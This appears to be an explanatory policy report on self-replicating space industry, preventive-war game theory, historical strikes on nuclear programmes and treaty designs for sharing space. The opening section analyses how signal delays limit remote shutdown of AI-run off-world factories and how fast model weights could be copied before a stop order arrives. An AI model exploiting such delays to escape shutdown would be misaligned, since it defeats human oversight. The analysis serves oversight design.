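The table assumes an AI system that thinks a thousand times faster than people and runs an industry that doubles every year. The asteroid is 2.5 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. The last column shows how much the industry could grow if remote shutdown failed and people had to send a ship.

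| Place | Time for a signal and reply | Distance a machine covers meanwhile at 1 metre a second | Equivalent wait for the AI system | Growth before a ship arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 2.6 seconds | 2.6 metres | 43 minutes | 6 per cent |
| Mars | 6–44 minutes | 0.4–2.7 kilometres | 4–31 days | Up to sevenfold |
| Asteroid | 25–58 minutes | 1.5–3.5 kilometres | 17–40 days | Up to fivefold |

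People on Earth could stop a slow machine on the Moon before it drove into a pit, but signals take too long to reach Mars for them to do the same there. A distant machine therefore needs local sensors and physical stops. Approving a new generation of factories from Earth is much easier, because an industry that doubles every year barely grows during an hour's delay.

Software can spread faster than factories can. Copying a one-terabyte model to another computer takes over two hours at one gigabit a second, so a supervisor on Earth who noticed quickly could interrupt the copying even if it were happening in the asteroid belt. At ten gigabits a second, the copy would take 13 minutes and finish before an order to stop could arrive. Slower links between computers would give distant supervisors more time to intervene.

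The Sun also interrupts contact. Mars passes behind it about every 26 months, and NASA usually stops sending commands to its spacecraft there for about two weeks. A dead man's switch with a one-day limit would shut down a Martian factory each time, unless a relay spacecraft could route signals around the Sun. Extending the limit to two weeks would let the industry grow by about 3 per cent without supervision.

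Once remote control has failed, travel time matters far more than signal delay. If a ship were ready within a month, people could reach the Moon three days after launch. People who had just missed a launch window to Mars might wait 26 months for the next one and then travel for seven months. For the asteroid, they might wait 16 months and travel for at least a year. The Moon is therefore a much safer place than Mars or the asteroid belt to test the first self-copying industry.

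## Weighing a preventive attack on a rival near breakout

If a rival state builds its own rockets and chips and ignores every request for inspection, other governments may consider force. A *preventive attack* is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, not to answer an imminent assault. Forethought's argument that one country could outgrow the world sets aside whether other countries would intervene militarily. Other countries might do so even if the rising country had threatened nobody and both sides would prefer a deal.

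### Why a deal can fail

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be some agreement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argues that one reason states sometimes fail to reach one is that a rising state cannot make a binding promise not to exploit its future strength. It would make the promise now, since that might prevent an attack, but nobody could hold it to the promise once it was strong. As Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both sides know this in advance, so the declining state may attack while it still has a chance.

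A preventive attack can happen even if neither side is greedy or mistaken. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace terms it would have to accept later more than it fears a later invasion. This closely fits the asteroid-mining scenario, because the leading company never attacks anyone.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the change in power must be. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, war is certain to look better to the declining state when

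D × (1 − d) > d

where D is the rise in the other side's chance of winning a war and d is the share of the disputed benefits that a war would destroy. If war destroys 10 per cent, a rise of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys 20 per cent, the rise has to exceed 25 points. If it destroys half, no rise is large enough.

The shift in power must also be fast. When power shifts gradually, the two sides can keep adjusting their terms. Powell gives the example of states bargaining over territory, where a small concession becomes dangerous if it includes a mountain pass that suddenly makes an attack much easier. Breakout could shift power just as suddenly. A lunar factory that makes 99 per cent of its parts looks much like one that makes them all, but only the first would stop if shipments of chips from Earth ended.

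Powell also describes a different reason to fight. Deterring a rival forever may cost more than one attempt to remove the threat. A government that expected to keep replacing a fleet of orbital interceptors for decades might reason this way.

### A model with two periods

A simple version of the argument has two periods, now and the future. Count everything in dispute now as 1 and the future as V. If the declining side attacks, it wins everything in both periods with probability p, gets nothing otherwise, and pays a cost c either way. Attacking is therefore worth

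p × (1 + V) − c

The best the rising side can offer is everything now, plus a share s of the future that it will still honour once it is strong. Accepting is worth

1 + s × V

Suppose p is 0.6, V is 10 and c is 1. Attacking is worth 5.6, so the declining side fights unless s is at least 0.46. If c is 6, attacking is worth only 0.6, and the declining side accepts even if it expects nothing later.

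| Assumptions | Value of attacking | Smallest believable share that keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6, V = 10, c = 1 | 5.6 | 46% |
| Higher cost (c = 6) | 0.6 | None needed |
| Larger future (V = 100) | 59.6 | 59% |
| Larger future and higher cost | 54.6 | 54% |
| As in the first row, but half of successful attacks only delay the rival | 2.6 | 16% |

A larger prize, V, raises the pressure to attack, because a fixed loss that would deter war over a small prize hardly matters against a large one. If the losses from war are fixed, analysts who count the whole cosmic endowment in V can therefore justify almost any war. But the losses from nuclear retaliation grow with V, because a destroyed country also loses its future. If attacking carries a 50 per cent chance of destruction, the expected value of winning halves however large V is. With V at 100 and the fixed loss, c, at 1, that risk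 lowers the share needed for peace from 59 per cent to 28 per cent.

A large enough share, if believable, removes the reason to fight whatever the value of V. Fearon points to the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. In space, that could mean helping a rival build its own industry, which is harder to take back than a promise of future payments.

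The model leaves out a good deal. Its basic version treats every successful attack as final, and the last row of the table shows how much depends on that assumption. Fearon doubts that preventive motives often cause a war by themselves. German leaders in 1914 were readier to risk war because they feared Russia's growing strength, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

### China, 1963 and 1964

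The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China had a bomb. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would join or tolerate action against the programme. Khrushchev showed no interest.

A State Department study the next year argued that a Chinese bomb would not greatly change the balance of power, and that an attack might miss unknown sites and delay the program by only a few years. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack. They preferred to let China test a bomb, though they left open joint action with Moscow and strikes in a war that began for other reasons. China carried out its test on 16 October.

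In terms of Powell's condition, the officials judged that D was small because America would still have a far larger arsenal. Their intelligence on China's program was poor. Analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so an attack on the plutonium reactor alone would have missed the source of the fuel. The two countries never fought a nuclear war, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. This one case shows that people can be badly wrong to believe they have a last chance to attack, though it does not prove that waiting was safe.

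### Iraq, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started running. Israel's government believed that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs, and that bombing it later would spread radioactive material. All the aircraft returned, and the attack did not lead to war with Iraq. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

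The raid itself succeeded completely, but its effect on Iraq's plans is disputed. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who drew on Iraqi sources, concluded that Iraq had been drifting towards the option of a bomb without an organised weapons programme, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start one in secret, using uranium enrichment, which was easier to hide than a reactor. Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But the war that followed, and the inspections after it, ended the secret programme.

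### Iran since 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 21 June. According to *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025), neither government presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a weapon. Iran did have over 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. American and Iranian negotiators were about to meet for a sixth round of talks when Israel attacked.

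A leaked American intelligence assessment put the delay at perhaps a few months, the Pentagon at one to two years, and Israel's atomic energy commission at "many years". Vice President JD Vance admitted that the United States did not know whether the uranium had survived. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argued that this hardly mattered, because the attack had destroyed the plant that could turn the uranium into metal for a bomb. His argument holds only until the owner builds another plant, but it would also apply to a lunar industry, where losing the only chip plant might matter more than losing a hundred solar collectors.

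The attack also ended much of the monitoring. Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors were due there on the 13th, the day the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Inspectors should check uranium enriched to this level every month, but they have not been able to verify Iran's stockpile since the attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). Iran refuses to discuss resuming inspections while the United States threatens further strikes. In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections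 resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

The 2025 strikes did not end the conflict. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran attacked American allies and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a worldwide fuel crisis. *US costs of Iran war rise to over $47 billion* (Stewart, 2026) reports that by late October the Pentagon's estimate of the war's cost was more than 25 per cent above its July figure. By 20 November the estimate had reached $48.3 billion, not counting damage to American bases, according to Israel National News' *Iran war costs US $48.3 billion* (2026). This second war had several aims besides the nuclear programme, so its cost cannot all be attributed to the 2025 strikes. But it does show that the length of the first campaign, 12 days, was a poor guide to how long the conflict would last.

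Iranian officials now talk more openly about building a bomb. Ali Shamkhani, a former defence minister, said in October 2025 that if he could return to the 1990s, he would support building one, according to INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*. Press TV's *Nuclear deterrence* (2026) quotes the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council as saying that the leadership is debating whether to keep its pre-war doctrine and has made no new decision. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, which has an interest in making the attacks look self-defeating. Such talk may also be a bargaining tactic, and the attackers are now less able to check whether it is.

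### Attacking a rival that has nothing to hide

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro explain why poor information is so dangerous. They argue that large, rapid shifts in power usually come from a state's decision to build weapons. If rivals could see that decision clearly and were prepared to attack, the state would expect an attack and would not start building, so no war would be necessary. If rivals cannot see it, the state may risk building in secret, and rivals may attack a state that is building nothing. Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear programme.

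By their argument, an owner of lunar industry has a selfish reason to publish its cargo lists. Publishing could spare an ordinary mine from a mistaken attack, and it would make it harder for a company planning a breakout to pass its site off as an ordinary mine. But openness protects an owner only if rivals hold back when the lists are reassuring. Israel attacked Iran the day after Iran declared a plant, which suggests to owners that openness won't protect them, even though Israel had planned its campaign long before.

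### Deterrence by sabotage

Writers on AI have applied the same reasoning to computing. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before any state builds superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose turning that danger into a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. No state would try to gain sole control of the most advanced AI, they argue, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, by physical attacks on data centres.

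They recommend that states make the steps of escalation clear, put data centres far from cities and agree on ways to inspect one another's projects. They also argue that the incentives for sabotage already exist, so states can only choose whether to manage them.

Critics, including the forecaster Peter Wildeford and researchers at RAND, doubt that the threat of sabotage would work as nuclear deterrence does. A government can see that a nuclear missile has hit a city, but it may not notice that a rival's AI has passed the point at which sabotage becomes urgent. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas sabotage has to succeed before the rival breaks out. If it fails, or only delays the project by weeks, the saboteur has started a conflict and gained little. States that expect sabotage will also hide, spread out and protect their computers, which makes their AI projects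 even harder to monitor.

Some of these objections are weaker for industry in space. Software can improve overnight, but a lunar industry needs months of launches, which rivals can count, and years of growth. Governments could also agree on a clearer line, such as no chip plant on the Moon without inspectors. And a government could delay an early-stage project by sabotaging launch sites, without destroying anything in space.

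The threat of a preventive attack weakens as the rival's industry grows, because after breakout whatever survives can rebuild. If the industry doubled every year, destroying 90 per cent of it would delay the rival by only about three years and four months, and destroying 99 per cent would delay it by less than seven years. Before breakout, the same attack might end the project, so a government that relies on this threat has to act early, when its evidence is weakest.

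A particular risk of computer sabotage is that it might leave a rival's industry under nobody's control. A flaw planted in a factory's designs could spread to every copy of the factory, which could make it an efficient weapon, but it could also damage the limits on replication or the means of shutdown.

### From a space race to a war on Earth

Destroying a robotic factory on the Moon would kill no one there, but the owner would probably see the attacker's rockets coming for about three days and could respond against targets on Earth. Striking a launch site is quicker and more likely to work, but it means bombing the rival's territory and killing staff at the site. Because the same sites launch military satellites, the rival could not tell at once whether the attack was aimed at its lunar industry or was the start of a general war.

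Attacks on satellites could cause similar confusion. The Belfer Center's *The New Space Race* reports that, according to American commanders, space and cyber forces were among the first to act in the 2026 war with Iran. A state whose satellites suddenly failed would therefore have reason to expect bombs next. A nuclear-armed state that lost its missile-warning satellites might think it was about to lose its ability to retaliate.

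Few rules limit the weapons that such an attack would use. The Belfer Center points out that the Outer Space Treaty bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit but does not cover anti-satellite weapons or cyberattacks. Many of the tools also have peaceful uses. For example, a spacecraft that can approach and repair a satellite can also disable one.

Fear of being attacked first adds to the danger. Fearon shows that a large advantage for whoever strikes first shrinks the range of deals both sides can trust. Suppose one state has interceptors in orbit and the other has lasers that can blind them. In a crisis, each does better by firing first. Leaders could then have only minutes to decide whether to attack, even if the dispute is over who will be stronger in 20 years.

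### What a decision-maker has to answer

A government considering an attack should first ask how close the rival is to breakout and how reliable that estimate is. It also has to estimate whether an attack would stop the rival or only delay it, how much harm retaliation would do, and whether there is still any offer that both sides could believe.

The evidence required for an attack depends on the cost of war, c. Take the model with p at 0.6 and V at 10, and suppose the declining side leaves its rival alone. If the rival is heading for breakout, the declining side gets nothing. If the alarm is false, it gets 60 per cent of the future. When c is 1, attacking looks better if the alarm has more than a 23 per cent chance of being right. When c is 3, the threshold is 57 per cent. When c is above 5.6, attacking looks worse even if the alarm is certain to be right. A government that underestimates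 the cost of war will therefore also require too little evidence. If it puts c at 1, it will act on an alarm that is wrong three times out of four.

Suppose country A's lunar industry is a year ahead of country B's, and B considers attacking it. The table gives B's share of their combined industry if both grow at the same rate afterwards and A does not retaliate.

| Setback to A | B's share if industry doubles yearly | B's share if it doubles every three years |
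|---|---|---|
| No attack | 33% | 44% |
| 3 months | 37% | 46% |
| 1 year | 50% | 50% |
| 2 years | 67% | 56% |

American estimates of the damage to Iran covered almost this whole range even after the bombing, and B would have to make its estimate before attacking. If A's retaliation set B's industry back by as much as B had set back A's, B's share would again be 33 per cent, or 44 per cent with slower growth, and the war would have changed neither country's share. If A did not retaliate and fell a year behind, it would become the declining side and have the same reason to attack that B had.

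Several mistakes recur in such assessments:

- Counting destroyed buildings as time gained. The sign is a damage report that lists sites but gives no estimate in months.
- Treating the cost of the first raid as the cost of the war. The estimate then has a line for aircraft and bombs but none for what the other side does next.
- Treating a capability as a decision. Iran could have made bomb fuel quickly, but that did not show it had chosen to.
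- Comparing an attack only with total defeat. This leaves out a negotiated share, a cut-off of supplies and a faster programme of one's own.
- Believing in a closing window. Analysts can test for this by checking how often earlier "last chances" passed without the predicted result.

### The case against prevention

The strongest objection is that an attack is rarely both necessary and effective. While an industry depends on imported chips, suppliers can stall it for years without killing anyone. Once it no longer needs those imports, survivors of an attack can rebuild it. Force has a clear advantage only between these two stages, or against a state that makes everything it needs at home. Such a state is likely to be a great power with nuclear weapons, and attacking it would risk the most harm.

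A state considering an attack also has more time than the term "breakout" implies, because at realistic doubling times a 100-ton seed would need at least two decades to match humanity's present power use. In that time the state could build its own industry, copy better designs or negotiate, and governments and technologies would change many times. An attack would give up these chances and start a war that does immediate harm, in order to prevent a domination that depends on six uncertain premises.

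An attack can also make those premises more likely. Iraq turned to a secret programme after the 1981 attack, and inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after the 2025 attacks. A space power that had been bombed once would have reason to hide its next seed, make its machines less dependent on operators on Earth and refuse inspection. It would also have less reason to share what it gained, which in the model lowers s, the believable share. A high enough s was the only thing that could have kept the peace however large the prize.

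Preventive attacks also have a weak basis in law. The UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and most lawyers do not extend this right to a threat that may appear decades later. If fear of a rival's future growth justified an attack, almost every large economy could claim the right to attack another. The people killed would include launch crews and residents of nearby towns who had no part in any plan to dominate the world.

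The case against prevention is weaker if breakout is fast. In the model, if industry doubled every month, a year's delay would be decisive and waiting could be fatal. But monthly doubling would need manufacturing methods that no one has designed. It would also leave too little time to confirm an alarm, and if an attack destroyed 99 per cent of the machines, the hidden ones that survived could rebuild the industry in under seven months.

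## Designing an agreement to share or delay space expansion

Whoever drafts a deal to prevent such a war has to decide what to limit, who must join, how to divide the gains, how to check compliance, how to enforce the terms and when they end.

### What to limit

| Limit | When it starts to matter | What members could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that could block launches | Now | Build industry of any size |
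| Self-replication, for example by banning chip plants beyond Earth | Before breakout | Grow with imported chips |
| Solar collection above a threshold | About five doublings after full closure, if the threshold is one gigawatt | Build anything smaller |
| Missions to other stars | Probably decades from now | Take the whole solar system |

A ban on weapons would help keep space accessible to everyone else, but it would not slow the leader. A ban on chip plants would restrict growth earliest. A limit on solar power is easier to check, and setting it at one gigawatt would give other governments at least 14 years to respond before a violator matched humanity's present power use.

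In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought's Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that limits could stay dormant until something triggers them, such as the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. That trigger could come too early or too late, depending on how the space economy is measured. Industry counts that include satellite television and navigation devices already put it at about $600 billion, over half of 1 per cent of world output, so ordinary satellite business could trigger the limits. But if only self-replicating industry counted, and it was measured by energy, a 100-ton seed would take about 13 doublings after full closure to reach 1 per cent. By then, cutting off its chips would no longer work. A better trigger would come before breakout, such as the first shipment of chip-making equipment to the Moon.

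### Who must join

If every state except the United States signed an agreement, it would cover only about a tenth of the mass that reaches orbit. A treaty should be judged by how much launch capacity it covers, but assessments often count only signatures. The United States and China have to join. The states that supply advanced chips and chipmaking machines should join too, because they can cut off a violator's supply at any time before breakout.

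A small group of countries can negotiate an agreement faster, but the states left out have no reason to respect its terms and may later become able to launch spacecraft. The group could promise them a share of space from the start and let them join without renegotiating.

### How to divide the gains

The choice of rule changes what each country gets far more than bargaining over details would.

| Country | Share by economic output | Share by population | Equal share for each UN member |
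|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26% | 4% | 0.5% |
| China | 17% | 17% | 0.5% |
| India | 4% | 18% | 0.5% |

Even the smallest of these shares would be enormous. If the world's 8.2 billion people divided the Sun's whole output equally, each person would have over 2,000 times the power that humanity uses now. Giving shares to individuals would also protect people whose governments might keep a national share for themselves. But if people could sell their shares, a few buyers might end up with most of them, so the agreement could allow leases but forbid sales.

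The agreement also has to define each party's share. Collectors in inner orbits get more light for the same area and can shade collectors farther out, so the terms should divide the sunlight rather than the collector area, and include rules for inner orbits.

Drafters could borrow a method for allocating mining sites from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. A company that wants to explore the deep seabed can propose an area large enough for two mines of similar value. The International Seabed Authority then chooses one half to reserve for developing countries or for its own use. Because the company does not know which half it will keep, it has little reason to hide the better one.

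### How to verify and enforce the terms

The agreement should make cargo lists and inspection visits compulsory and extend inspection to collectors orbiting the Sun. AI might make states more willing to accept these terms. Forethought suggests surveillance that checks compliance without exposing other secrets, and AI negotiators that exchange confidential information, report only the deal they reach and delete the rest.

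Cutting off a violator's supplies works only until breakout, so the agreement also needs controls that members build into the industry before then. For example, several members could each hold part of the command keys to every large plant. Forethought also imagines AI systems, called "treaty bots", that both sides could trust to enforce an agreement, and armed forces whose own software prevents them from breaking it. Nobody has shown that a rival could verify such software, and a hidden flaw would undermine the agreement.

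An enforcer strong enough to defeat any member of an agreement may also be strong enough to rule all the members. Fear of this helped defeat the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic work and that no country be able to veto punishments. The Soviet Union expected America's allies to control the authority, and the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working. A space authority would be safer if it had inspectors but no industry or weapons of its own, and if members had to agree separately before anyone used force.

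### When the terms end

The Outer Space Treaty lets a member leave on one year's notice, which would be far too short for an agreement on self-replicating industry. Suppose one member is ready to start building on the day it leaves, but its rivals need eight years from the notice to start their own industry. The leaver then has a seven-year head start, which gives it a 99 per cent share of the industry if industry doubles every year, or 83 per cent if it doubles every three years. The notice period should be at least as long as the slowest important member would need to catch up.

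A fixed expiry date creates a similar danger, because everyone will prepare for it. If, when a halt ends, one member has 1,000 tons of mining equipment it can quickly convert and another has 100 tons, the first starts more than three doublings ahead and wins 91 per cent of the two members' total. A halt therefore has to limit what members build while it lasts.

The 1991 agreement that bans mining in Antarctica handles expiry better. From 2048 any full member can call a conference to review it, but the ban is meant to continue until binding rules on mining are ready to replace it. An agreement on space could set a review date and continue the halt on expansion until members agree how to share space. It would still need a strict rule on withdrawal, because the Antarctic agreement lets a member leave if an approved change to it takes too long to come into force.

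### Comparing five designs

| Design | A member leaves once ahead | A non-member starts alone | The enforcing body becomes dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary halt | Hard to get ahead if the halt covers factories, until it ends | Gains a lead while the members wait | Unlikely if it only inspects |
| Fixed shares | Keeps whatever it has built | Faces members who are already growing | Possible if it can reassign shares |
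| Joint ownership of the first large projects | Needs the other members' keys and parts, but takes its skills with it | Faces one large shared industry | Most likely, because the project is itself the largest industry |
| Caps on each actor's share | Starts from no more than the cap | Faces members who are larger together | Possible if it can cut back the largest member |
| US–China bargain | No third party to punish it | Unlikely soon, harder to prevent later | The two powers could together dominate everyone else |

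A halt is the design most vulnerable to outsiders. If members take two years to detect an outsider's industry and another year to start their own, the outsider wins an 89 per cent share against a single rival when industry doubles every year, or 67 per cent when it doubles every three years. Members could shorten the delay by storing a finished seed on Earth under joint guard. The halt should also end automatically once inspectors confirm that an outsider has started.

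Outsiders also cause problems in practice for existing agreements. The United States never joined the Law of the Sea convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American licences for mining the international seabed without waiting for the International Seabed Authority's rules.

Joint ownership deals with outsiders better than delay does, because the members keep building. Intelsat, the satellite organisation, shows that ownership can change without the project breaking up. When it began in 1964, its American member held about 61 per cent and managed the system. Later rules tied each member's investment to its use of the satellites and limited any member to 40 per cent of the votes on the board. An American withdrawal from Intelsat would not have threatened the other members' independence, but a withdrawal from a shared lunar industry could, so that industry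 would need a stronger safeguard, such as placing essential factories under different members' control.

Caps on each member's share can fail if members combine. With a limit of 30 per cent, two members together can hold more than half of the total, and with a limit of 20 per cent, three can. The agreement therefore has to count companies and states under common control as one actor, and inspectors need to look for secret alliances as well as secret factories.

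A bargain between the United States and China would be easier to negotiate than a treaty among all states. In their November podcast for Forethought, Parrack and Davidson discuss why American launch dominance could shape a "grand bargain" between the two countries even if no space race happens. One reason is that the terms of a deal depend on what each side could do without it. If China had more industry on Earth and the United States controlled most access to space, the United States could offer launches and a protected share of space in return for a share of China's growth or limits on that growth.

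The two countries would still find it hard to hold each other to an agreement. Other states might also refuse to accept it, since the two together produce only about 43 per cent of world output. Giving the rest of the world a guaranteed share and a role in inspections would reduce the danger that the agreement would lead to the two rivals jointly ruling everyone else.

### Whether to act before AI advances further

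Forethought proposes acting now on resources within the solar system and on missions to other stars. States could ban the ownership or use of solar system resources, require UN approval for it, or agree on norms, and any of these measures could be temporary. They could also require a high degree of international consensus for missions to other stars. Forethought thinks a clause on such missions might meet little opposition because few governments are paying attention to them.

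The main reason to seek an agreement soon is that nobody yet knows who will win the race to superintelligence. In principle, the United States and China could each promise now to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins. Once one of them has won, it has little reason to make that promise. Negotiations also take years, and decisions about asteroid mining may set precedents for much larger uses of space. Clear law would help even without an enforcing body, since other states would be more willing to act together against a plainly illegal seizure.

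The writer who divided the contest for the future into three stages also wants early action, but mainly through the space industry. The writer proposes spreading concern for the long-term future among its workers, joining the leading companies, and pressing for caution and wide participation in the rules on asteroid mining, manufacturing in space and solar power satellites. The rules for a Dyson swarm would probably develop from these. Working through the industry would be easier than agreeing a treaty, but employees and industry norms could hardly restrain an owner determined to seize power.

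Others would wait, because advanced AI might make today's plans obsolete, suggest better institutions or provide verification tools that do not exist yet. Early drafters may also regulate the wrong thing, as the 1 per cent trigger shows. Forethought accepts this argument for problems that will arise late and stay solvable. It would therefore postpone decisions about how to settle other stars, but agree early that nobody should settle them until those decisions are made. The same approach makes sense within the solar system. States could agree now on inspection, notice periods and a ban on unilateral breakout, and leave detailed shares until they know more about the technology.

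### The risk of freezing a bad order

A strong agreement could do lasting harm. Forethought warns that a global government with AI enforcement and no outside competitors might keep its constitution for an extremely long time. It also warns that nations could make agreements that stay in force even after all of them regret signing. Critics of central coordination argue that competition has driven much of humanity's moral and political progress, and that a single authority over expansion could become a tyranny or let civilisation stagnate.

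These are good reasons to keep an agreement narrow. It could limit self-replicating industry and leave each member's laws, culture and economy on Earth alone. Members could also require the authority's powers to lapse unless a large majority renewed them. The ban on unilateral breakout would stay in force even then, because members could recover more easily from a few years without an inspector than from losing a race to expand into space.

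How much would be lost by delaying space expansion depends on whose benefits count. The loss is tiny over the very long term, because the expansion of the universe puts only a few galaxies a year out of reach. A century's delay would lose a few hundred of the roughly 10 billion available. For people alive now, a century without the benefits of space industry could be a serious loss. But energy use on Earth is still almost six doublings below the waste-heat limit, so a halt in space would leave room for a lot of growth on Earth. The losses from a halt would rise as Earth approached that limit, so that would be a natural time for the agreement to schedule a review.

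### Worked example: a fixed split or a race

Bloc A produces 60 per cent of the two blocs' combined output and Bloc B produces 40 per cent. They consider dividing the Sun's light in the same proportion instead of racing for it, which would give the winner all of it.

Each bloc's choice depends on how much it values extra resources. Suppose their value rises with the square root of the share, so that four times as much sunlight is worth twice as much. The smallest share a bloc will accept is then the square of its chance of winning. With a 60 per cent chance, A would accept as little as 36 per cent of the sunlight to avoid the risk of getting nothing.

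| A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of its chance | Least A accepts | Least B accepts | Would both accept 60–40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 36% | 16% | Yes |
| 70% | 70% | 49% | 49% | No, but both would accept 50–50 |
| 95% | 5% | 90% | Under 1% | No, but both would accept 95–5 |
| 95% | 40% | 90% | 16% | No, and no other split would work |

A prefers the 60–40 split if it thinks its chance of winning is below 77 per cent, and B prefers it if it thinks its own chance is below 63 per cent. If only A expects to win, A rejects the split and B has little to bargain with. If B does not share A's view of the race, they cannot agree unless racing would waste part of the prize. If it would waste a fifth, the smallest share each would accept falls by a fifth, to 72 per cent for A and 13 per cent for B in the last row, and they could then agree on 80–20.

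Forethought's case for an early bargain relies on the same preference for safety. Forethought argues that both powers would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them. Most people would, but a bloc whose ideology valued every star equally would be indifferent between the two. In the first row, such blocs would have no reason to prefer the 60–40 split to a race unless the race wasted something.

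B also has to believe that A will keep its word. In the first row, if B would get nothing after a betrayal, it should sign only if it thinks A is at least 63 per cent likely to honour the split.

At realistic doubling times, the loser of a race would also probably get a share. Suppose industry doubles yearly, A's seed is 1.5 times as large as B's, and each bloc is equally likely to start two years before the other. A would then win 86 per cent if it started first and 27 per cent if it started second. With the same preferences as before, A would accept as little as 52 per cent and B as little as 38, so the 60–40 split still works, though both gain less from it. If A learns that it will start first, it will demand 86 per cent.

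### The talks in 2026

The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) is the main forum for space law, and its 110 members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, reports that the committee's June session ended without an agreed report or an agenda for 2027. Members could not agree on a term for poorer countries, because the United States rejected "developing countries" and China wanted to keep it. A funding shortage had already cut a day from the session and left the UN's space office struggling to keep its register of space objects up to date.

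Forethought expected states to make major new agreements on space by about 2027. Martinez reports that the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space could not agree to hold a summit proposed for Vienna in 2027, which would have been the obvious occasion. The most relevant work is on mining. Finland welcomed the continued work of a group on space resources at the committee's June meeting, according to the UN transcript, *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session*.

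A separate UN working group is due to meet until 2028 to discuss how to prevent an arms race in space, but it can only make recommendations. Its first full session, in April 2025, ended without an agreed agenda, according to Project Ploughshares' *Open in Name Only*. Members disagree about whether to start with voluntary norms or binding law. The Brussels Times' *EU warns of rising threats in space* (2026) reports that the European Union wants both.

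Broad support for the goal has not resolved that dispute. The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution on preventing an arms race in space passed by 177 votes to 2, with one abstention, according to Reaching Critical Will, which follows UN disarmament talks. The United States had asked for the vote.

None of these talks addresses self-replicating industry. Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), delivered at the arms-race group's third session in July, comes closest. It mentions manufacturing in orbit as a reason for states to share more information. The foundation suggests using Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, under which members already agree to tell the UN about the nature, conduct, locations and results of their activities as far as is feasible. A government could use the same article to report how much of its own equipment a lunar site makes and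 which parts it still imports, without waiting for a new treaty.
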